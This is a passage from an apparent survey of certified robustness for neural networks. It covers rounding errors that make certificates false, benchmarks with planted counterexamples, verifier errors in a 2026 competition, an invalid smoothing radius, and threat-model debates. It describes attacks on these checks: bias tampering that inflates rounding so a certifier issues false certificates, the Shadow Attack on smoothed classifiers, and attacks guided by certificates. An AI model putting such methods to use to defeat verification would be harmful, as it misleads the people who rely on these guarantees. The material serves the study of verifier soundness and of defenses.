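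They also attacked randomized smoothing, whose certificates allow an error probability of 0.1 per cent. With very strong noise (σ = 7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and 100 noisy copies, the attack succeeded on 21.1 per cent of certified images. With 10,000 copies the rate fell to 4.8 per cent, and reducing σ to 1 as well lowered it to 0.05 per cent. Rounding is unlikely to explain most of this, because rounding error doesn't shrink as the number of copies grows. The attack tried 1,000 altered images per original and succeeded if the estimated vote flipped on any of them, so a close vote could flip by chance. Jin and colleagues list how their success rates relate to the allowed error probability as an open question.

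Two earlier attacks had needed special conditions. In 2020 Zombori and colleagues fooled a complete verifier with a specially built network. In work published in 2021, Jia and Rinard changed the brightness of a test image and found an adversarial example inside the radius that a verifier had certified for the altered image. Their example refutes that certificate, but it lies outside the certified ball of the original image. Jin and colleagues found violations around unaltered test images.

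### Networks that run in floating point

Rounding causes problems in the deployed network as well as in the certifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified, meaning they had proved mathematically that the program does what it should. The certifier does all its own arithmetic with exact fractions, but its guarantee assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

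Floating-point rounding can make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though its global constant usually overstates how fast the margin can fall. Murray tested three 32-bit networks and found 30 false certificates for each, all at ℓ2 radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter. The radii depend on the number format. Violations appeared at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009 with 16-bit arithmetic, and only below about $5\times10^{-15}$ with 64-bit arithmetic.

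At commonly used radii (0.3 on MNIST, 0.25 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 on CIFAR-10), an attack found no false certificates among the test images. Most images pass the check by a wide margin, and rounding errors in these networks are tiny. But the certifier does not measure the size of these errors, so someone who controls the weights can enlarge them undetected.

Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the resulting contribution. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic, stored numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so an activation of 0.7 becomes 1,000,000.6875, and subtracting the million leaves 0.6875. The output layer adds up many such errors. The changes are to biases, which don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's results stay nearly the same.

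The altered MNIST network classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of these the attack found a valid image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST (2.5 per cent of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent). An attack can miss adversarial examples, so there may be more false certificates.

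A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and adds a separate bound on the rounding. In outline, suppose rounding can change any margin by at most $D$ anywhere in the ball, and let $\hat m_j(x)$ be the margin that the computer reports. The reported margin at a perturbed input is then at least $\hat m_j(x) - L_j\varepsilon - 2D$, because rounding can mislead once at each end. The certificate holds if

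$$\hat m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon + 2D,$$

so the correction shortens the certified radius by $2D/L_j$. With a margin of 0.4, a constant of 1 and $D = 10^{-6}$, the radius falls from 0.4 to 0.399998. If someone alters the weights so that $D$ grows a millionfold, no certificate remains. The method also has to prove that no number in the network becomes too large to store.

The corrected certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. It certified slightly fewer images than before on four of five datasets and noticeably fewer on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. GPUPoly, part of the public verifier ERAN, also accounts for rounding, but in Murray's tests with 32-bit arithmetic it certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. The number of certificates lost to correct rounding therefore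 depends heavily on how tightly a method bounds the errors.

The same network can also give different results on two machines, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, and graphics processors and software libraries add in different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding $10^8$, $-10^8$ and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000. A bound on the rounding has to allow for whichever order the deployed system uses. Jin and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2021 showing that a verifier designed for floating-point networks does not necessarily work for quantised ones, which store each weight in a few bits to save memory.

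### Tests with a known answer

Errors in a verifier are hard to notice because normally nobody knows the right answer. Two sets of test problems have known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) consists of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which are adversarial examples hidden from verifier developers. Any claimed proof of robustness on a problem with a planted counterexample is false. The networks learn to misclassify the planted points and to classify almost everything around them correctly. The points have to be hard to find because most verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof, and if the attack succeeded, the code that produces proofs would never run.

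The opposite test uses problems for which the correct answer is "robust". In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build networks that can be proved robust with a short argument. For instance, $t + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ equals $t$ whenever $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$. If every feature first passes through a function like this, the rest of the network receives the same input everywhere in the ball, so its decision cannot change, no matter how many layers follow. The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 problems, with up to ten minutes for each.

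| Verifier | Correct proofs | False claims of an adversarial example | No answer | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0% |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 | 1.1% |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 | 0% |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 | 3.9% |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 | 1.0% |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false claims to numerical tolerances, since several verifiers failed when the radius was 99.9 per cent of the exact one. The known answers are not all equally certain. For 31 problems, the exact radius comes from a mixed-integer solver, which itself works in floating point. For 22 problems with polynomial activations, the researchers searched from 50 random starting points for a decision boundary inside the ball and kept the problem if they found none, which does not prove that none exists.

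These 225 problems cannot reveal false proofs, because a program that always answered "robust" would get a perfect score on them. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof by making separate problems with a radius larger than the exact one. In one popular verifier, a preliminary step checked the rival classes in turn but returned only the result for the last one. The program therefore reported an image as robust if class 9, the last on the list, could not win, even when class 3 could. The developers have since corrected the error. The paper does not name the tool because of anonymity requirements for review.

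### Errors in the 2026 competition

The verification competition has no answer key for most problems, so the organisers check the counterexamples that tools submit. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the problem's constraints by less than a small tolerance. Suppose the problem is to check stability up to radius 0.1, and the nearest adversarial example is at 0.10005. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, this point would be accepted as a counterexample, although a tool that proved stability at 0.1 would also be right.

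In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required each submitted input to satisfy the constraints exactly. They ran it through one fixed version of a standard program for executing networks and checked the output. If the output met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was valid, and any tool's claimed proof was wrong. If the output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still received full points, but the counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that a point extremely close to the boundary may still pass or fail because of rounding in the reference program.

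Under these rules, eight of the 13 tools had answers that counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Problems settled | Counted as incorrect | Incorrect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

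The error counts include answers where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply one, so they are not counts of false proofs. This probably explains the errors of Agate, an early version of a tool by a single developer, since all 254 of its accepted answers were proofs. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 came from the set of sentence classifiers, which suggests one recurring fault.

The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v, had no errors on this count. But the organisers can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same problem. Verifiers are most needed on problems where attacks fail, and a false proof there would go undetected and earn ten points.

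### A smoothing method with an invalid radius

Better arithmetic does not fix a wrong formula. AuditVotes (Lai et al., 2026) uses randomized smoothing but discards noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure, then puts the winning label's share of the remaining votes into the standard radius formula. This can overstate the radius, as the earlier one-feature example showed. A valid calculation must also count the discarded copies.

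Khilji and colleagues prove that no formula based only on σ and the vote shares after filtering can work for every filter. For any winning share below 100 per cent, some filter puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. But the standard formula stays valid if the filter keeps a convex set of points, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its members.

They then examined the image classifier released with AuditVotes, using the published filter, which keeps a copy only if the classifier's top probability exceeds 0.9. On CIFAR-10 the filter kept 49 per cent of the copies on average. The table gives the share of images classified correctly with a radius above 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set of the same kind as CIFAR-10.

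| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula (not a valid certificate) | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Same filter, valid formula | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| No filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The filter appeared to raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 percentage points, but with a valid formula it lowers certified accuracy by seven. The decision may still stay the same throughout a radius that the valid formula does not support, so Khilji and colleagues searched for actual failures around 128 images chosen without looking at the classifier's outputs. For 12 of them, they found a different label inside the stated radius and confirmed it with fresh noise samples. The changes lay at 86 to 99 per cent of a lower bound on that radius. The search may have missed some failures, so 12 is a minimum for this sample, and they do not present it as an estimate for the whole dataset.

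### Sound rounding, verified programs and checkable proofs

Jin and colleagues recommend handling rounding in the certifier with interval arithmetic and outward rounding. The program replaces every number with an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval contains the true value. In the three-digit example, $\sqrt2$ becomes the interval from 1.41 to 1.42, and the radius becomes the interval from 1.40 to 1.42. The program certifies the lower end, 1.40, which is below the true distance of 1.414. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

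Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not safe. For one linear classifier with extreme weights and inputs, Jin and colleagues measured rounding errors of up to about 1,000 in the radius. PyRAT's developers say in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that it maintains floating-point soundness in its own bounds. PyRAT gave no wrong answers in Troxell and colleagues' test and had none counted against it in the 2026 competition, but this is only weak evidence that all its proofs are correct.

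A formal proof about the certifier can rule out programming errors, as long as it covers the code that people run. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier, but it computes Lipschitz constants with exact fractions, which is prohibitively slow for large networks. Murray's method is orders of magnitude faster because it uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the error. He checked its mathematics in Rocq, a program that verifies formal proofs. However, the certifier he ran in the experiments is a separate, unverified Python program, so a mistake in translating the theory into Python could still produce a false certificate.

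A verifier can also output its proof so that a simpler program can check it. For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.4, the proof would list two cases, with a lower bound on the margin of 0.2 when the second unit is on and 0.7 when it is off. For a larger network, it would list every branch of the search and the multipliers that give its bound. The checker has to confirm that the branches cover the whole ball and that each bound is positive, which takes no searching and little code. Such a proof would expose the error with the last rival class, because the case for class 3 would be missing. It would not reveal a false formula such as the one in AuditVotes, or rounding in the deployed network, unless the checker's own rules accounted for them. The 2026 competition did not require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having verifiers supply one whenever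 they claim that a property holds.

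## What lies outside the certified ball

Even a sound certificate with correct rounding covers only one ball around one input. Many images outside that ball look the same to a person as the image at its centre. Brightening each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by five steps out of 255 makes the photograph look slightly lighter, but the ℓ2 size of the change is $388 \times 5/255$, or about 7.6. That is more than twice the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified few ImageNet images.

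Gilmer et al. (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any norm. In a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift inverts every pixel. Two images at the same ℓ2 distance from a photograph can also differ greatly in how much they resemble it. Enlarging the ball therefore adds images that nobody would confuse with the original, while still leaving out many that look the same.

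### Wrong labels with large certificates

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for images that get both a wrong label and a large certificate. If an altered image has a certified radius $r$ for the wrong class, every image within $r$ of it gets the same wrong label. The original image gets the right label, so it must be at least $r$ away from the altered one. The attack therefore needs a large perturbation that a person hardly notices.

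In outline, their Shadow Attack tries different wrong classes $\bar y$ and minimises

$$\ell(x+\delta,\bar y) + \lambda_c\,C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\,D(\delta).$$

The first term is the loss for the wrong class, so lowering it pushes the classifier towards that class. $C$ grows when the perturbation shifts the average level of a colour channel, $TV$ when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and $D$ when red, green and blue change differently. Keeping all three small produces a smooth pattern of lighter and darker patches, which can have a large norm. To fool randomized smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues average the loss over 400 noisy copies, which moves the vote to the wrong class. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

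The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radii for natural images and for the attack's images.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attack images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

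Ghiasi and colleagues write that their adversarial images get larger certified radii on average than natural images. That is true on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, which may have made the radii smaller.

The attack also worked on networks certified with interval bounds. On eight CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an average of 28.8 per cent of natural images got the right label with a certificate, while the attack got a wrong label with a certificate for 32.7 per cent. At 2/255 the shares were 46.1 and 50.2 per cent. The paper's text gives the attack a success rate of roughly 15 per cent at 2/255, which contradicts its table. The paper shows sample images but reports no test with human viewers, so readers have to judge how natural the images look.

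All of these certificates are valid, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends judging a defence only by attacks within the limits it claims to withstand. By that standard, the Shadow Attack is useful research but does not break the certified defences, because it falls outside their limits. It does refute the common misreading that a large certified radius is evidence of a correct label.

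Certificates can also help an attacker who wants to change the input as little as possible. No adversarial example lies within the certified radius, so the attacker can skip that region. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10 per cent. A service that returns a radius with every answer may therefore be easier to attack than one that keeps the radius private.

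### The dispute over small norm balls

In the standard setting, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and can make any perturbation up to a fixed norm. Gilmer and colleagues found this setting in more than fifty papers on defences and argue that it rarely fits a real attacker. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers tolerate obvious changes. Malware authors can rewrite a program completely as long as it still does its damage. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable.

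The strongest MNIST defence of the time was an adversarially trained network designed to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. An attack that altered only background pixels, but by any amount, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, although the digits stayed readable. A cruder attack, which drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause a misclassification and no access to the weights.

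In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and note that many defences make it easier, because they raise the error on such images.

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point in a separate subsection of the paper. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. He recommends weighing accuracy on unaltered inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear.

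Suppose that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 95 per cent of unaltered images right and none under attack. The 2026 competition's CNN-7 for radius 8/255 gets 57.2 per cent of unaltered images right and at least 35.5 per cent under any attack within that radius. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, the two are equally accurate when

$$95\,(1-q) = 57.2\,(1-q) + 35.5\,q,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 52 per cent. For the network trained for 2/255, which gets 83.5 per cent of unaltered images right and at least 66.0 per cent under attack, the break-even share is about 15 per cent. Both figures assume that every mistake costs the same and that attackers stay inside the ball, which is the assumption in dispute.

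Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend the norm ball as a threat model. They concede that real attackers can make larger changes than the ball allows, and that it gives attackers too much power by assuming they control every pixel. But they consider robustness within the ball a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, because an attacker who can alter an input freely can also make any small change inside the ball. They also argue that nobody can formalise what it means for two images to look alike, whereas a norm ball has an exact definition that a proof can use. *RobustBench* likewise describes robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

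The argument is strong for a service that accepts uploaded files, because the uploader controls every pixel. It is weaker for a stop sign, because the attacker's changes reach the classifier only through paint, light and a camera. Mangal and colleagues also claim that robustness in norm balls is the foundation for other kinds of robustness, but this claim has to be tested by experiment. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best solutions for norm balls seemed not to carry over to other attacks, while *RobustBench* cites papers that found benefits against kinds of perturbation not used in training. These results need not conflict, because the benefit can depend on which perturbation is tested.

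### Camera movement and learned perturbations

A verifier can certify robustness to a physical change directly instead of using a norm ball. The MetaRoom problems in the 2026 verification competition apply this approach to camera movement. The classifiers recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and the verifier must prove that the label stays the same while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as typical ranges.

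The certified distance is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot moving at one metre per second covers in ten microseconds. If a camera sees 60 degrees across an image 56 pixels wide, one pixel spans about a degree, more than 4,000 times the certified rotation.

For these problems, the views over the range of motion were rendered from a three-dimensional scan of the room, and the lowest and highest value of each pixel were recorded. The verifier works with the resulting box of 5,376 intervals, which contains every view in the range but also many mixtures of pixel values that no camera position could produce. The proof has to cover those mixtures too, which is probably one reason the ranges of motion are so small.

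In principle, many small proofs could cover a larger movement. A proof that covers 0.00001 metres in each direction spans 0.00002 metres, so covering a movement of one centimetre would take 500 proofs. Covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000, and covering every combination of the two would take a million. A real camera can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so covering all its movements would take many more.

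Other problems in the competition describe the changes with an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic variations. In one set, the generator shears handwritten digits and a classifier reads the result. In another, the generator takes a taxiing aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings, and draws what the aircraft's camera would see. A second network steers from that image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and varies only the generator's inputs, so the proof can cover images that are far apart in norm. But the proof holds only for images the generator can produce, so it guarantees nothing if real rain or glare looks different.

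### Proofs over a whole range of states

Some control problems in the competition have no central input. In a set called cersyve, the verifier has to prove two properties of a safety certificate, which is a network that marks some states of a controlled system as safe. No state marked safe may violate the system's constraints, and the state that follows any state marked safe must also be marked safe. Together, these properties keep the system safe indefinitely if it starts in a state marked safe. The proof has to cover every state in a bounded state space.

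This is possible because the systems have only two to six state variables and the networks only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The network under test also contains the controller and the equations of motion, so the proof depends on those equations being right. Suppose a system's position $s$ becomes $0.9s$ at each step and the safe positions lie between −1 and 1. Under this equation, a system that starts in the safe range never leaves it. But if the equation omits a gust of wind that can add 0.2, the position can go from 1 to 1.1, and the guarantee no longer holds.

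A related set of 80 problems concerns a simulated drone. Its controller comes with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall at every step until the drone reaches its target. The equations of motion come from a small network trained to imitate the drone's behaviour, so the proofs apply only to the imitation. Extending them to the drone would require a separate bound on the network's error.

The aircraft collision problems also use ranges of states. Four properties apply to each of the 45 networks, and six more apply to one network each. In earlier tests, some of the problems took days and others never finished, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN settled each one within a 116-second limit.

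### Text and images together

A safety filter for posts with text and images has to resist changes to both. Words are discrete, so an ℓ2 ball does not describe an edit to a sentence. Earlier methods certified filters against a limited number of edits to the text alone. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify a filter against up to $d$ changes to the text combined with an ℓ2 change to the image. They add random noise to both parts and measure the share of noisy copies that the filter flags as unsafe. The post counts as unsafe if this share is above a threshold, which they set well below one half.

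Separate certificates for the text and the image do not add up to a joint one. Suppose the filter flags 60 per cent of the noisy copies of a harmful post and the threshold is 20 per cent. The image noise has σ = 0.5, and the text noise hides the one word that the attacker can change in 70 per cent of the copies. If only the image changes, the certified radius is

$$0.5\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.6)-\Phi^{-1}(0.2)\big) \approx 0.55.$$

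If only the word changes, the copies that hide it stay the same, so the flagged share falls by at most 30 points and stays above the threshold. Each change alone is therefore harmless within its limit. But the word change may lower the share to 30 per cent, and at that share the same formula gives a certified radius of only 0.16 for image changes.

Delattre and colleagues calculate the joint worst case directly by applying the likelihood-ratio argument behind the smoothing radius to both changes at once. In the example, this gives an image radius of 0.19, slightly more than 0.16, because in the worst case the copies that show the new word have already lost their flag, so the image change can remove flags only from the others.

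The method was tested on memes in which the text and the picture are each harmless but the combination is not. A simpler method that randomly drops parts of the text and image certified none of these memes, because the remaining parts rarely include the harmful combination. The guarantee covers only posts that the filter already flags, not harmful posts that it misses, and it does not limit what a language model behind the filter might write.

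### Network traffic

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies smoothing to language models that read the statistics of a network connection and label it as normal or as an attack. Li adds noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Adding noise to other features made the smoothed classifier abstain more often without covering any change the attacker could make directly. Fine-tuning on noisy examples mattered more, raising certified accuracy on two datasets from 14–57 per cent to 68–100 per cent.

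Li warns that these results are not a full certificate against his attacker, who may change every controllable feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget). Covering that budget requires a certified ℓ2 radius of at least ε times the square root of the number of features. The table gives the required radii for his three budgets.

| Dataset | Controllable features | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
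| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

At the smallest budget, between 55 and 100 per cent of the test connections in these datasets reached the required radius. Each certificate uses only 200 noisy copies because every copy requires a run of the language model. With 200 copies, the radius cannot exceed 1.83σ, or 0.46 at σ = 0.25, so no connection can meet the middle budget at that noise level. Across all the noise levels tested, the median radii ranged from about 0.45 to 0.96, too small for the largest budget.

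Some simple edits also fall outside the ball. A flag in a packet header is either off or on, so flipping it changes its value by 1 on the normalised scale, which is more than any of the median radii. Changing the timing or volume of traffic also alters overall flow statistics, some of which the certificate holds fixed.

### Deployed and regulated systems

There is little evidence here that certificates protect systems in everyday use. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted and that companies deployed models despite their vulnerability to adversarial examples. Le and Cao argue for dependable verification by listing safety-critical uses of deep learning, including Tesla's Autopilot, airborne collision avoidance, nuclear reactor monitoring, and medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. They do not present these as certified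 systems.

The competition's aviation problems come closest to regulated use. The collision networks are a standard test for verifiers, but a proof about them applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft uses the same weights. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The company says that aviation authorities will require high-assurance methods before they approve such products, and it presents the networks as a realistic test case for future aircraft systems.

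The properties of the Collins networks show what a certificate might look like outside image classification. Some require the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the 400 to 800 sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others concern how the estimate responds when readings shift steadily in one direction. Both kinds apply around individual test inputs. A third kind requires the estimate to fall within a stated range whenever the readings fall within given ranges. Proofs of this kind come closest to a rule an engineer could write into a specification.

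The competition's two sentence classifiers also relate to regulation. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other recognises requests for medical advice. The proposers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger language models.

A deployed system could also run a certifier on every new input and refuse to answer when the check fails, as Mangal and colleagues describe. This would extend certification beyond the test set, but users would often get no answer. At a radius of 8/255, the competition's CNN-7 would give a correct, certified answer for about 35 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, and would either refuse or give a certified wrong answer for the rest.
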